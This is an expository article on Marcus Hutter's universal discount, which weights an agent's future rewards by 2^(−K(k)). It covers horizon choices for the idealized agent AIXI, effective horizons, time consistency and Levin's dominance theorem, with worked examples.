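# Hutter's universal discount: weighting future rewards by the Kolmogorov complexity of time

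## Why does an agent with no fixed lifetime need a discount?

The universal discount is a rule that sets how much a reward counts according to when it arrives. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, proposed it for an idealized agent that may run forever. The rule belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. An agent and its environment interact in cycles numbered from 1. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, here always a number between 0 and 1. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. Defining that task requires choosing the period over which rewards count, and every simple choice causes problems for an agent with no fixed end.

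Hutter's idealized agent, AIXI, assumes only that some computable process generates its environment. In each cycle it considers every program that would have produced the observations and rewards it has received so far, given its past actions. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its influence and simple explanations count most. For every possible way of acting from now on, AIXI adds up the reward each program would give until some final cycle m and averages the totals using the weights. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest average. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIXI as the optimal policy in a mixture of environments. No computer can carry out this procedure, so AIXI serves as a theoretical model of a powerful agent, not as a design for one.

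The recipe does not specify the horizon m. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) called this choice the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model, but AIXI also depends on the reference computer that runs the programs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proved that an unlucky or adversarial choice of computer can make the agent misbehave drastically. Better learning would not settle the horizon, because even an agent that knew its environment perfectly would still need to know how far ahead to look.

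For some tasks the gap is harmless. If the cycles fall into independent episodes, as in a long series of chess games, any horizon that reaches the end of the current game leads to the same move. The gap becomes a problem when the agent's current action can matter arbitrarily far into the future.

### The obvious choices

If the designer knows that the agent will run for exactly m cycles, the agent should maximize its total reward up to cycle m. But usually nobody knows m. As Hutter points out, how long people are willing to run an agent often depends on how well it performs, so its lifetime depends partly on the behaviour that the lifetime is supposed to determine.

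A designer might instead let the agent look a fixed number of cycles ahead, as chess programs do, and move this window along as time passes. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives an example in which such an agent never receives any reward. The agent has a button that gives a reward only once, and pressing it in cycle k gives a reward of (k − 1)/k. The reward therefore grows the longer the agent waits, from 1/2 in cycle 2 to 2/3 in cycle 3 and 3/4 in cycle 4. An agent that looks two cycles ahead compares pressing now with pressing in the next cycle, finds the next cycle better, and waits. One cycle later it faces the same comparison, so it drops its plan to press the button and waits again, and this repeats forever.

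One could also drop the final cycle and let m grow without limit. Hutter can settle the technical question of whether this limit exists, because with finitely many actions, at least one is optimal for arbitrarily large values of m, and the agent can take that one. The real problem is what the agent then does, which Hutter illustrates with an example of work and holidays. The agent receives a reward of 0 for each day of work and 1 for each day of holiday, and after √l consecutive days of work it may take l days of holiday. Two days of work earn four days off, ten earn a hundred, and a thousand earn a million.

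Take an agent with a lifetime of m days that knows this rule. Because the holiday grows with the square of the work, one long stint beats several short ones. The best plan is to work for the first s days and rest for the remaining s², where s + s² = m. Solving for s gives a total reward of

s² = m + 1/2 − √(m + 1/4).

With a lifetime of m = 110 days, the agent works 10 days and rests 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would earn only two thirds of m, about 73. With m = 1,001,000, the agent works 1,000 days and rests a million, so it spends less than 0.1% of its life working. By this measure, agents do better the longer they live.

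But s grows with m, so the holiday begins later as m increases, and in the limit it never comes. The agent works for ever and its total reward is 0, the worst result the environment allows. Hutter calls immortal agents lazy, and this one is lazy in that it keeps postponing the holiday, its only source of reward. He expects AIXI to fail in the same way once it has learned the rule from experience.

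Choosing a huge finite m does not help much. Hutter wondered whether any sufficiently large and simple number might do, and gave 2^(2^16) as an example. In the holiday example, an agent with that lifetime would work for about 2^32768 days, a number with nearly ten thousand digits, before its first day off. An observer could not tell it apart from the immortal agent. Hutter conjectured that the infinite limit gives correct behaviour in environments where the past and the future are less closely linked.

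Another candidate is the average reward, defined as the limit, if it exists, of the mean reward over the first m cycles as m grows. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of agents of this family, presents average reward and discounting as the two usual remedies when an infinite sum of rewards diverges. Rewards in any finite stretch of time do not affect the limit. An agent that wastes its first billion cycles and then behaves perfectly has the same average as one that behaves perfectly throughout, so the criterion gives an agent no reason to start today. In some environments the limit does not exist. If rewards come in blocks that double in length (one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on), the running mean keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

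The standard remedy is a geometric discount, which makes later rewards count for less by giving the reward of cycle k the weight γ^k, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. The infinite sum then converges, and the agent does not change its plans merely because time passes. The discount can also represent an unknown lifetime. If the agent survives each cycle with probability γ, then γ^k is the chance that it survives k cycles, and weighting by γ^k amounts to averaging over the possible lifetimes. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists modelling unknown termination times as one reason the method is standard.

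Geometric discounting introduces a time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) cycles, which somebody has to choose. In the holiday example, an agent with γ = 0.95 no longer works for ever. By direct calculation, its best plan is to work 5 days, rest 25, and repeat, so it spends about 83 percent of its days on holiday. With γ = 0.99 the best plan is 11 days of work and 121 of rest, or about 92 percent. Neither agent ever lengthens its work stints, although ever longer ones would bring the share of holidays as close to 100 percent as one likes. The stints of 5 and 11 days come from γ alone, since nothing in the environment singles out those lengths.

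Hutter illustrates the general point with games. Looking 5 moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess, and for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. The same problem appears in the simplest learning tasks. For any γ below 1, an agent facing several slot machines with unknown odds can settle permanently on an inferior machine, because the information from further trials would increase its reward too late to matter. Moving γ towards 1 lengthens the horizon, but the limiting policy can be as poor as the immortal worker's.

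### General discounts and how far they reach

Nothing forces the weights to follow a geometric pattern. A discount, in general, is any sequence of non-negative weights γ_1, γ_2, γ_3, ... with a finite total. The remaining weight from cycle k onward is

Γ_k = γ_k + γ_{k+1} + γ_{k+2} + ...

and the value of a sequence of rewards, seen from cycle k, is the weighted average

V_k = (1/Γ_k) Σ_{i≥k} γ_i r_i,

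where r_i is the reward of cycle i. Dividing by Γ_k keeps the value between 0 and 1 however small the weights have become. A fixed lifetime is a special case, with weight 1 up to cycle m and 0 afterwards.

In this scheme each weight belongs to a cycle and stays with it. Cycle 500 has the weight γ_500 whether the agent looks at it from cycle 1 or from cycle 499. This makes every such discount time-consistent, meaning that plans do not change merely because time passes. The reason is visible if one splits off the first reward:

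V_k = (γ_k r_k + Γ_{k+1} V_{k+1}) / Γ_k.

Once cycle k is over, its reward is fixed, and whatever maximizes the rest of V_k also maximizes V_{k+1}. The agent with the button had no such guarantee, because its weights shifted with each cycle.

Discounts can be compared by their effective horizon, which measures far-sightedness. The effective horizon at cycle k is the smallest number of cycles h for which Γ_{k+h} is at most half of Γ_k, so rewards after that point carry at most half of the remaining weight. Some definitions use another fraction ε in place of one half. The horizon is useful because, as Leike proves, an agent that ignores all rewards beyond its ε-horizon changes its estimate of the value by at most ε.

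For example, the quadratic discount γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)) gives the rewards from cycle k onward a total weight of Γ_k = 1/k, because each term 1/(i(i+1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i+1) and the intermediate terms cancel. This remaining weight halves when k doubles, so the effective horizon is exactly k. An agent in cycle 1,000 looks about 1,000 cycles ahead, and in cycle 1,000,000 it looks a million ahead. The table lists this discount with others from Hutter's 2006 comparison and adds numbers for two ages of the agent.

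| Discount | Weight γ_k | Remaining weight Γ_k | Effective horizon | At k = 1,000 | At k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, m = 10,000 | 1 up to cycle m, then 0 | m − k + 1 | about (m − k + 1)/2 | 4,501 | agent has ended |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 0.95^k | 20 · 0.95^k | ln 2 / ln(1/0.95) | 14 | 14 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/k | k | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Power, exponent 1.1 | k^(−1.1) | about 10 · k^(−0.1) | about 1,023k | about 1 million | about 1 billion |
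| Near-harmonic (from k = 2) | 1/(k ln² k) | about 1/ln k | about k² | about 1 million | about 10^12 |

A threshold of one half makes the short-sighted discounts look closer to the far-sighted ones than a lower threshold would. With one tenth, the horizons at k = 1,000 are 45 cycles for the geometric discount, 9,000 for the quadratic and about 10^30 for the near-harmonic.

The more slowly the weights fall, the further ahead the agent looks. The only limit is that the weights must have a finite total, which rules out the harmonic weights 1/k. There is no slowest permissible discount, because any discount in the table can be slowed again and again by replacing its remaining weight Γ_k with √Γ_k. Cycle k then gets the new weight √Γ_k − √Γ_{k+1}, and the total is still finite. The new remaining weight halves only when the old one has dropped to a quarter, so one replacement lengthens the horizon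 from 14 cycles to 28 for the geometric discount, from k to 3k for the quadratic, and from about k² to about k⁴ for the near-harmonic.

Whatever discount formula a designer chooses, some other formula therefore makes the agent more far-sighted. Hutter responded in 2003 by basing the weights on the complexity of the cycle number, γ_k = 2^(−K(k)), though by 2006 he was recommending the quadratic discount. The 2003 proposal rests on three ideas from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of programs.

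### Prefix complexity, the Kraft inequality and approximation from below

The prefix complexity K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes a fixed universal machine print the number k and halt. A universal machine can simulate every other machine. The machine can find the end of a self-delimiting program from the program alone, so no such program can be the beginning of another.

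Ordinary binary notation lacks this property. After reading 10, a reader can't tell whether the number is complete, which would make it 2, or continues, as in 101, which is 5. A simple fix is to put zeros in front of the binary form, one fewer than it has digits. The numbers 1 to 5 become 1, 010, 011, 00100 and 00101. A reader counts the zeros and then knows how many digits to expect. This code uses nearly two bits per binary digit. Hutter quotes a better general upper bound on K(k), which is log k + 2 log log k plus a constant, with logarithms to base 2.

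The true figure is far lower for some numbers. For example, 10^100 has 333 binary digits, but a short program can print it by writing a 1 followed by 100 zeros. Such numbers are rare. There are fewer than 2^323 programs shorter than 323 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the numbers below 2^333 can have one. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant, because a program of fixed length can make one machine simulate the other. The constant does not depend on k, but it may be large.

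The Kraft inequality guarantees that the weights 2^(−K(k)) sum to at most 1 over all k. Tossing a fair coin endlessly produces a string of bits that begins with a particular ℓ-bit program with probability 2^(−ℓ). Since no program is the beginning of another, the string can begin with at most one of them, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events sum to at most 1. The programs 0, 10 and 110, for instance, give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. The sum can exceed 1 if one string is the beginning of another, as with 0, 1 and 00, which give 5/4. The sum of 2^(−K(k)) includes only one program for each k, its shortest, so it is also at most 1. The weights therefore have a finite total and qualify as a discount.

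However, no program can compute them. A program can only approximate them from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value, and we can't tell how close the estimates are. A quantity that can be approximated this way is called lower semicomputable (Hutter's word in 2003 was "enumerable"). A simple example is a function that equals 1 if a given program eventually halts and 0 if it runs for ever. To approximate it, we run the program with an initial estimate of 0 and raise the estimate to 1 if the program halts. The estimate is eventually right, but while it is 0, we can't tell in general whether it will change, because no method can decide for every program whether it halts.

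The weight 2^(−K(k)) can be approximated from below by running all programs in parallel, giving each a little more time in every round. Leike describes the same method for a close relative of these weights. Whenever a program halts after printing k, its length is an upper bound on K(k), which gives a lower bound on the weight. If the first program to print k has 20 bits, the weight is at least 2^(−20), about one in a million. If a 12-bit program prints k a year later, the estimate rises by a factor of 256, and it could rise again if a 9-bit program that will print k is still running. The procedure will eventually confirm any true statement that the weight of cycle k is above a given fraction, but it may never confirm a true statement that the weight is below a given fraction.

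## What did Hutter propose, and how much does each cycle weigh?

The universal discount multiplies the reward of cycle k by 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints k. Each extra bit halves the weight, so cycles with simple numbers count for more. Hutter presents the idea in a few sentences of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, in a section on the choice of horizon, and gives no proofs. He states that this discount has the largest possible horizon among lower semicomputable discounts whose weights have a finite total, and that the horizon grows faster than any computable function. He also compares the weights with those of a near-harmonic discount, which fall only slightly faster than 1/k.

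### Hutter's reasons and the date of the idea

In the same passage, Hutter considers weights of the form k^(−α), which make the agent look ahead in proportion to its age. He finds this attractive because people aged k years seldom plan for more than about the next k years, and he grants that it may be all anyone needs in practice. But he is uneasy, on theoretical grounds, about limiting the horizon from the beginning. He favours the universal discount because a designer who wants a more short-sighted agent can still get one by shrinking the later rewards.

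Hutter nevertheless ends the section unsure whether the horizon matters much once it is large and simple, or whether it will turn out to be a central problem for planning in any AI system. His closing paragraph doesn't mention the universal discount.

The likely reason is that he wrote most of the section earlier. His technical report of April 2000, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, already has the k^(−α) weights, the remark about people's plans, the unease about a limited horizon, the lazy immortal agent and the closing doubt, in nearly the same words, but it does not have the universal discount. Neither does the shorter discussion in his report of December 2000, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. There he is more optimistic about large horizons, and suggests that a large enough horizon,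 a general enough prior, or both would remove most of the difficulty of balancing exploration (trying things to learn about them) against exploitation (using what one already knows).

Hutter therefore added the universal discount after December 2000, and probably no earlier than 2002, when he says he introduced general discount sequences. The date 2003 comes from the title page of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which is dated 17 January 2003. Hutter first issued that report as *A Gentle Introduction to The Universal Algorithmic Agent AIXI*. The text under the later title cites his book on AIXI, which came out after January 2003, so he must have revised the report, and the passage on the universal discount may not have been in the January version. The report appeared in 2007 as a chapter of *Artificial General Intelligence*, so the safe range for the passage is 2001 to 2007.

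### Bounds on a single weight

Nobody can compute the weights exactly, but Hutter gives bounds on them. Every weight is at least c/(k log² k), where c is a positive constant that depends on the universal machine, and most weights are no more than 1/k.

The lower bound follows from the upper bound on K(k) given earlier, log k + 2 log log k plus a constant. If C is that constant, then

2^(−K(k)) ≥ 2^(−(log k + 2 log log k + C)) = 2^(−C) / (k log² k),

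so c is 2^(−C). This holds for every cycle from the second onward, because any number can at least be written out in binary with a note of its length. A more economical note of the length gives a better bound, of the form c/(k log k (log log k)²), with a different constant.

Hutter doesn't derive the bound of 1/k, but it follows from the Kraft inequality by counting. The numbers with 20 binary digits run from 524,288 to 1,048,575. There are 2^19 of them, and all are below 2^20, so any that weighs more than 1/k also weighs more than 2^(−20). If this block has a total weight W, fewer than W · 2^20 of its numbers can weigh that much, which is less than a fraction 2W of the block. The same calculation works for any number of digits. Since all the blocks together weigh at most 1, no more than a hundred of them can weigh 0.01 or more. In each of the remaining blocks, fewer than 2 percent of the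 cycles weigh more than 1/k. This fraction tends to zero as the number of digits grows, because the total weight of each block does.

Leaving the constant c aside, the two bounds differ by a factor of log² k, which is about 400 at cycle one million and about 1,600 at cycle one trillion. Between those cycles, 1/k falls by a factor of a million, so for most cycles the weight follows 1/k fairly closely.

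Hutter compares the universal discount to a near-harmonic one with weights k^(−(1+ε)), where ε is small and positive. Since log² k grows more slowly than any positive power of k, even the lower bound on the universal weights eventually exceeds the near-harmonic weights, however small ε is. For ε = 0.1 and c = 1, this happens at about k = 10^43. The comparison applies only to individual weights of typical cycles and is a poor guide to the horizon. A power discount has a computable horizon proportional to k, while Hutter says that the horizon of the universal discount grows faster than every computable function.

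Some cycles weigh far more than the bound of 1/k. A program can print 10^n from the number n and a fixed instruction, so the weight of cycle 10^n is at least c′/(n log² n) for some constant c′. This lower bound shrinks slowly as n grows, while 1/k shrinks tenfold with each added zero. Such exceptions occur at arbitrarily large k, but they make up a smaller share of the numbers as k grows.

### A worked example with a computable code

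A simple code can stand in for K to show what the weights look like. It can write a number as a 0 followed by the number's Elias delta code, a standard self-delimiting code. It can also write a power a^b as a 1 followed by the delta codes of a and b. A cycle's toy weight is 2^-L, where L is the length of the cycle number's shortest description in this code. No description is the beginning of another, so the toy weights also sum to at most 1.

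The delta code first gives the count of a number's binary digits, using the code with leading zeros described earlier, and then the digits without the initial 1. For example, 10 is 1010 in binary, which has four digits. The code for 4 is 00100 and the remaining digits are 010, so the delta code of 10 is 00100010, which has 8 bits. The delta code of 6 is 01110, which has 5 bits.

One million is 10^6, so the code needs 14 bits, with 1 for the flag, 8 for the 10 and 5 for the 6. The number 999,999 is not a power of a smaller number, so it has to be written out. It has 20 binary digits, and the code uses 1 bit for the flag, 9 for the length and 19 for the digits after the first, which makes 29. For 10^100 the code needs 20 bits, with 1 for the flag, 8 for the 10 and 11 for the 100.

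| Cycle k | How the toy code writes it | Cost in bits | Toy weight | Toy weight divided by 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999,999 | written out | 29 | 2^(−29) | about 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^6 | 14 | 2^(−14) | about 61 |
| 1,000,001 | written out | 29 | 2^(−29) | about 0.002 |
| 10^100 | 10^100 | 20 | 2^(−20) | about 10^94 |
| 10^100 + 1 | written out | 350 | 2^(−350) | about 0.000004 |

A reward in cycle 1,000,000 counts 2^15 = 32,768 times as much as the same reward in cycle 999,999. Even cycle 10^100 weighs 512 times as much as cycle 999,999. Most cycles get little weight, as 999,999 does, because only 1,111 of the first million numbers are perfect powers, about one in 900, and any number k that the code has to write out weighs less than 1/k.

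The toy code has a short form only for powers, whereas a program can use any computable pattern, such as the six nines in a row in 999,999. Because a fixed program can translate the toy code into ordinary numbers, K(k) exceeds k's length in the toy code by at most a constant, but it can be far below that length.

The toy code also makes the spikes too narrow. Adding a fixed instruction to subtract 1 turns any program that prints k into one that prints k − 1, so the true weights of neighbouring cycles differ by at most a constant factor, however large k is. The toy ratio between a power of ten and its successor, which is 2^330 at 10^100, keeps growing for larger powers, and the true ratio cannot. More generally, a program can print 10^100 + j by combining a program for 10^100 with one for j, so the weight j cycles after the spike is at least a constant times 2^(−K(10^100)) · 2^(−K(j)). A true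 spike therefore has sloping sides. The large differences in weight are between a simple cycle and typical cycles of similar size, most of which are not close to it. In the example, 999,999 is best read as standing for such a typical cycle.

### Why the weight belongs to the cycle and not to the delay

In Hutter's formula, k is the number of the cycle, so each cycle keeps the same weight, as with the other discounts described earlier. One could instead apply the formula to the delay, giving a reward d cycles in the future the weight 2^(−K(d)), but the agent would then change its plans as time passes.

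People show a familiar version of this behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. To find out which discounts avoid such reversals, they let the agent use a new list of weights in every cycle. Write w_k(t) for the weight that the agent in cycle k gives to the reward of cycle t. The discount is time-consistent if, in every environment, the agent's best plan for the cycles still to come is the same under all the lists it has used so far. They prove that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a number α_k such that

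w_k(t) = α_k · w_1(t) for all t ≥ k.

In other words, the later lists must be rescaled copies of the first.

One direction of the proof holds because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every plan's value by that number, so the best plan stays the best. For the other direction, suppose the agent initially gives cycle 10 three times the weight of cycle 11, but later only twice the weight. It must choose between a reward of 0.4 in cycle 10 and a reward of 1 in cycle 11. Measured in units of cycle 11's weight, the earlier reward is initially worth 1.2 and the later one 1, so the agent prefers the earlier reward. When the earlier reward's value falls to 0.8, the agent switches to the later one. Whenever the ratio of two weights changes, some pair of rewards produces such a reversal, so a time-consistent discount must keep all the ratios fixed.

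The universal discount passes this test because the agent uses the same weights 2^(−K(t)) in every cycle and only divides them by the remaining weight Γ_k. The test depends only on the ratios between weights, so it doesn't matter that the weights are uncomputable or that they jump up and down.

Weights based on delay are almost never time-consistent. When the agent moves from cycle 1 to cycle 2, its list of weights shifts by one place. The shifted list is a rescaled copy of the original only if each weight is the same multiple of the one before, which makes the discount geometric. Lattimore and Hutter credit this 1955 result to the economist Robert Strotz and also derive it from their own theorem. The weights 2^(−K(d)) can't be geometric, because they never fall below c/(d log² d), as geometric weights eventually do.

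Under the toy code, an agent can reverse its preference between two rewards as time passes. For example, it might have to choose between a reward of 1/2 after 1,000,000 cycles and a reward of 1 after 999,999 cycles. The second is larger and comes sooner. But a delay of 1,000,000 has a weight of 2^(−14), so the first is worth 2^(−15), while the second is worth only 2^(−29). The agent therefore prefers the first by a factor of 16,384. One cycle later, the delays are 999,999 and 999,998. Both take 29 bits to encode, so the larger reward is now worth twice as much and the agent switches to it. It switches back 1,999 cycles after the start, because the smaller reward's delay is then 998,001, which is 999² and takes only 21 bits. In the next cycle it reverses again. If nothing forces an early decision, it will reverse hundreds of times before either reward arrives.

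Some inconsistencies are less serious than this one. Lattimore and Hutter also bound how much an agent can lose by changing its plans, as judged by its original weights. The bound adds up the changes in the weights from each cycle to the next, so rounding errors in a geometric discount, for example, do little harm. With 2^(−K(d)), the whole list shifts in every cycle and the weights change by the same total amount each time, so the bound keeps growing with the number of cycles and doesn't rule out large losses.

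Hutter attaches the weights to cycle numbers, which prevents the reversals but leaves the odd preference in place. In cycle 1, an agent with the toy weights prefers a reward of 1/2 in cycle 1,000,000 to a reward of 1 in cycle 999,999, and it still has that preference when cycle 999,999 arrives.

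## In what sense is it universal and free of parameters?

Hutter's discount is universal in the sense that its weights 2^(−K(k)) are, up to a constant factor, at least as large as those of every other discount that a program can approximate from below. Without the restriction to discounts that a program can approximate in this way, no discount would be largest in this sense.

### No discount is the largest

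The square-root method for lengthening horizons, which gives cycle k the new weight √Γ_k − √Γ_{k+1}, also makes the weights larger, while their total stays finite. To compare the two sets of weights, write the old one as a difference of squares:

γ_k = Γ_k − Γ_{k+1} = (√Γ_k − √Γ_{k+1})(√Γ_k + √Γ_{k+1}).

The new weight is therefore the old one divided by √Γ_k + √Γ_{k+1}. This divisor tends to zero as k grows, because the remaining weight Γ_k does, so the ratio of the new weight to the old grows without bound. For the quadratic discount, where Γ_k = 1/k, the ratio is about √k/2, or about 50 at cycle 10,000 and 500 at cycle one million.

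Mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century that no convergent series converges most slowly. Gnanapragasam (2019), in *Infinite Series*, proves this with the closely related weights γ_k/√Γ_k and concludes that no single series can be used in a comparison test to decide whether every other series converges. J. Marshall Ash draws each of these weights as a rectangle of width γ_k and height 1/√Γ_k, and places the rectangles side by side under the curve 1/√x. The area under that curve between 0 and Γ_1 is 2√Γ_1, so the weights have a finite total.

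Combining discounts does not get around this. Given an infinite list of discounts, each with a total of at most 1, a designer can add half of the first, a quarter of the second, an eighth of the third and so on. The sum is also a discount, and it is at least a positive constant times each discount on the list. But the square-root method turns this sum into another discount that decays more slowly than every discount on the list.

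### Levin's theorem

It may therefore seem odd that *Precise Expression for the Algorithmic Information Distance* (2020) describes a series that "converges as slow as possible". The comparison covers only lower semicomputable series. Within this class a largest discount does exist, a result that *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* credits to the mathematician Leonid Levin. His theorem provides a lower semicomputable discount m with a total of at most 1 and the following property. For every other such discount γ there is a constant c > 0 with

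m(k) ≥ c · γ_k for every cycle k.

The constant may depend on γ but not on k. The limit of 1 on the total is only a convention, since multiplying all weights by the same number changes no decision. Bienvenu, Muchnik and colleagues (2012), in *Limit complexities revisited [once more]*, note that −log m(k) equals K(k) up to an additive constant, so the weights 2^(−K(k)) are within a constant factor of m(k) and are also a largest discount.

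The proof mixes an infinite list of discounts, as above, but a program must be able to produce that list. It can go through all programs and read the output of each as a stream of lower bounds of the form "the weight of cycle k is at least q". Many programs produce nonsense, and no method can identify them all in advance. The listing program therefore accepts a new bound only if the largest bounds accepted from the same program for each cycle still add up to at most 1. A program that approximates a permissible discount from below never breaks this rule, because its estimates never exceed the true weights. The rule reduces the output of any other program to some permissible discount. The resulting list m_1, m_2, m_3, ... contains exactly the lower semicomputable discounts with a total of at most 1, with repetitions.

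The mixture, which *On Gács' quantum algorithmic entropy* (2014) writes out explicitly, is

m(k) = (1/2) m_1(k) + (1/4) m_2(k) + (1/8) m_3(k) + ...

It sums to at most 1, and a program can approximate it from below by running the approximations of all the listed discounts in parallel. It is also at least 2^(−n) times the n-th discount on the list, as the theorem requires.

It remains to compare m(k) with 2^(−K(k)). One half is immediate: 2^(−K(k)) is itself on the list, so m(k) is at least a constant times as large. The other half turns the rising estimates of m(k) into short programs. Whenever the estimate for cycle k rises above a new power of two, 2^(−l), one reserves a codeword of l + 1 bits for k. If the last reservation was for 2^(−l), the codewords for k use up at most

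2^(−(l+1)) + 2^(−(l+2)) + ... = 2^(−l),

which is less than m(k). Over all cycles the reservations therefore add up to at most 1. By a converse of the Kraft inequality, one can then choose the codewords so that none is the beginning of another, even though the requests arrive one at a time. The shortest codeword for k gives it a weight of at least m(k)/4, and the universal machine can run the decoder at the cost of a fixed number of extra bits.

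### Why the class matters

The theorem depends on the mixture belonging to the class it dominates. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) examines which other classes have this property. The fully computable ones do not. In the case of discounts, a program can search any computable discount for a cycle with a weight below 1/4, then for a later one below 1/16, then for one below 1/64, and so on. The search always succeeds because the weights tend to zero. Giving these cycles the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on produces another computable discount, which exceeds the first at those cycles by factors of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. The search fails for the universal discount because no program can keep confirming that its weights lie below smaller and smaller fractions.

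The square-root method fails for a similar reason. Suppose the estimates so far give cycle k a weight of 0.1 and all later cycles nothing. The method then gives cycle k a new weight of √0.1, or about 0.32. If the later cycles turn out to have a total weight of 0.8, the new weight of cycle k drops to √0.9 − √0.8, or about 0.05. Estimates that approximate a weight from below must never decrease, but these can. No other program can approximate the enlarged weights from below either. If one could, Levin's theorem implies that the weights would be at most a constant times 2^(−K(k)), but they exceed 2^(−K(k)) by an unbounded factor.

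The quadratic discount is different because its remaining weight is known exactly. Its enlarged version is still computable and, after rescaling, never exceeds the universal discount. The result stays in the class however many times the method is repeated.

A program can approximate the enlarged universal weights in a weaker sense, with estimates that converge but may go down as well as up. Hutter proves that no member of this wider class dominates all the others. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* mentions another class larger than the lower semicomputable one, the cumulatively enumerable semimeasures found by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which does contain a member dominating all the rest. The choice of class is therefore also a decision, though it is well motivated and involves no number to adjust.

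*Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) shows that some computable discounts, even ones whose weights never rise, come within a constant factor of the universal weights at infinitely many cycles. No computable discount can stay that close at every cycle, because it would then dominate all other computable discounts, which is impossible.

### Larger weights do not guarantee a longer horizon

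Hutter states that the universal discount has the largest possible horizon. This claim differs from Levin's theorem, which compares weights cycle by cycle, because the effective horizon depends on how the remaining weight is spread over the future.

For example, a new discount could be half the quadratic discount plus an extra weight of 4^(−n) at each cycle 10^n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It is at least half as large as the quadratic discount everywhere, and far larger at the powers of ten. Yet at cycle one million its effective horizon is a single cycle, because about three quarters of the remaining weight lies on that cycle, while the quadratic discount has a horizon of a million cycles. The new discount's horizon is a single cycle at every power of ten.

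Levin's theorem implies that the universal discount's remaining weight is always at least a constant times that of any other discount in the class. But Hutter's statement about horizons needs a further argument, and the example shows that it must be interpreted carefully for individual cycles.

### Imitating other discounts by paying less

Levin's theorem also explains why a designer can "mimic" more short-sighted discounts, as Hutter puts it, by shrinking the rewards. Suppose the designer scores the agent's performance in cycle k as s_k, between 0 and 1, and wants the agent to maximize the total of γ_k s_k for some discount γ. If γ is lower semicomputable, there is a positive constant c such that c · γ_k never exceeds 2^(−K(k)). The designer can therefore set the reward in cycle k to c · γ_k · s_k, which lies between 0 and 2^(−K(k)). An agent that maximizes the sum of these rewards makes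 the same decisions as one that maximizes the designer's intended total, because the two sums differ only by the factor c.

The constant depends on how complicated γ is. If the mixture gives the n-th discount on the list the weight 2^(−K(n)) instead of 2^(−n), the constant becomes about 2^(−K(γ)), where K(γ) is the length of the shortest program that approximates γ from below. A discount that takes 100 bits to describe shrinks all payments by a factor of about 10^30. This does not matter to an idealized agent that compares totals exactly, but if someone had to make the payments in units with a minimum size, they would round to zero.

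Hutter's passage leaves open who applies the weight 2^(−K(k)), and the argument works out differently in the two cases.

If 2^(−K(k)) is an upper limit on the reward at time k, the agent adds up the rewards it receives without weighting them, so it doesn't need to know K(k). For a computable discount γ, the designer needs only γ_k and a small enough constant c. The designer can find such a c by writing a program for γ and counting its bits, with an allowance for fixed overhead. Hutter's formula fits this reading because it places the rewards themselves in the interval [0, c · γ_k], which lies inside [0, 2^(−K(k))].

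If 2^(−K(k)) is a factor by which the agent multiplies each reward, as in the general formula for V_k, a payment of c · γ_k · s_k is discounted twice. To imitate γ, the designer has to cancel the agent's own weight and pay

c · γ_k · 2^(K(k)) · s_k.

This reward is never more than 1, so it is permissible, but the designer cannot compute it. Running programs gives only upper bounds on K(k), and a bound 10 bits too high makes the calculated reward 1,024 times too large. The error is worst at cycles whose short descriptions take a long time to find, where the calculated reward may exceed 1.

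Neither reading gives the designer both advantages Hutter mentions. With the ceiling, imitation is easy, but the agent looks only as far ahead as the rewards lead it to. A designer who wanted the full universal horizon would have to set the reward for a perfect score to 2^(−K(k)), which again requires computing K(k). With the factor, the agent has the universal horizon from the start, but the designer cannot reliably shorten it.

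Reading the universal discount as a ceiling also makes it less necessary. After rescaling, every discount in the earlier table fits under the computable ceiling 1/(k log² k). The universal ceiling also covers slower discounts and those that put extra weight on simple cycles. By the search argument above, no computable ceiling covers all computable discounts. A designer who wants to allow all of them therefore needs an uncomputable ceiling, though it is hard to see who would need that much freedom in practice.

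### Changing the clock or the machine

Unlike γ^k, the formula 2^(−K(k)) contains no adjustable number. It also depends much less than other formulas on how one numbers the cycles. Suppose a computable rule relabels the cycles without using any label twice. A program that prints the old number, combined with the rule, gives a program that prints the new label. Conversely, a program that prints the new label can be extended to find the old number by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on until the rule gives that label. The two complexities therefore differ by at most a constant, and the weights by at most a constant factor.

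Starting the count at a different date is a mild way to relabel the cycles, and renaming cycle k as 2^k is a drastic one. Under a geometric discount with γ = 0.95, cycle 20 has a weight of about 0.36. After the drastic relabelling it becomes cycle 1,048,576, and its weight drops to about 10^(−23,358). The quadratic discount's weights now fall about fourfold with each cycle, and its horizon no longer grows. Under the universal discount, the relabelling changes each weight by at most a fixed factor, however late the cycle.

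The choice of universal machine affects the weights by at most a constant factor. AIXI already needs such a machine to weight the possible environments, so a designer can reuse it for the discount without adding a choice to the model. This is the strongest argument for calling the universal discount free of parameters.

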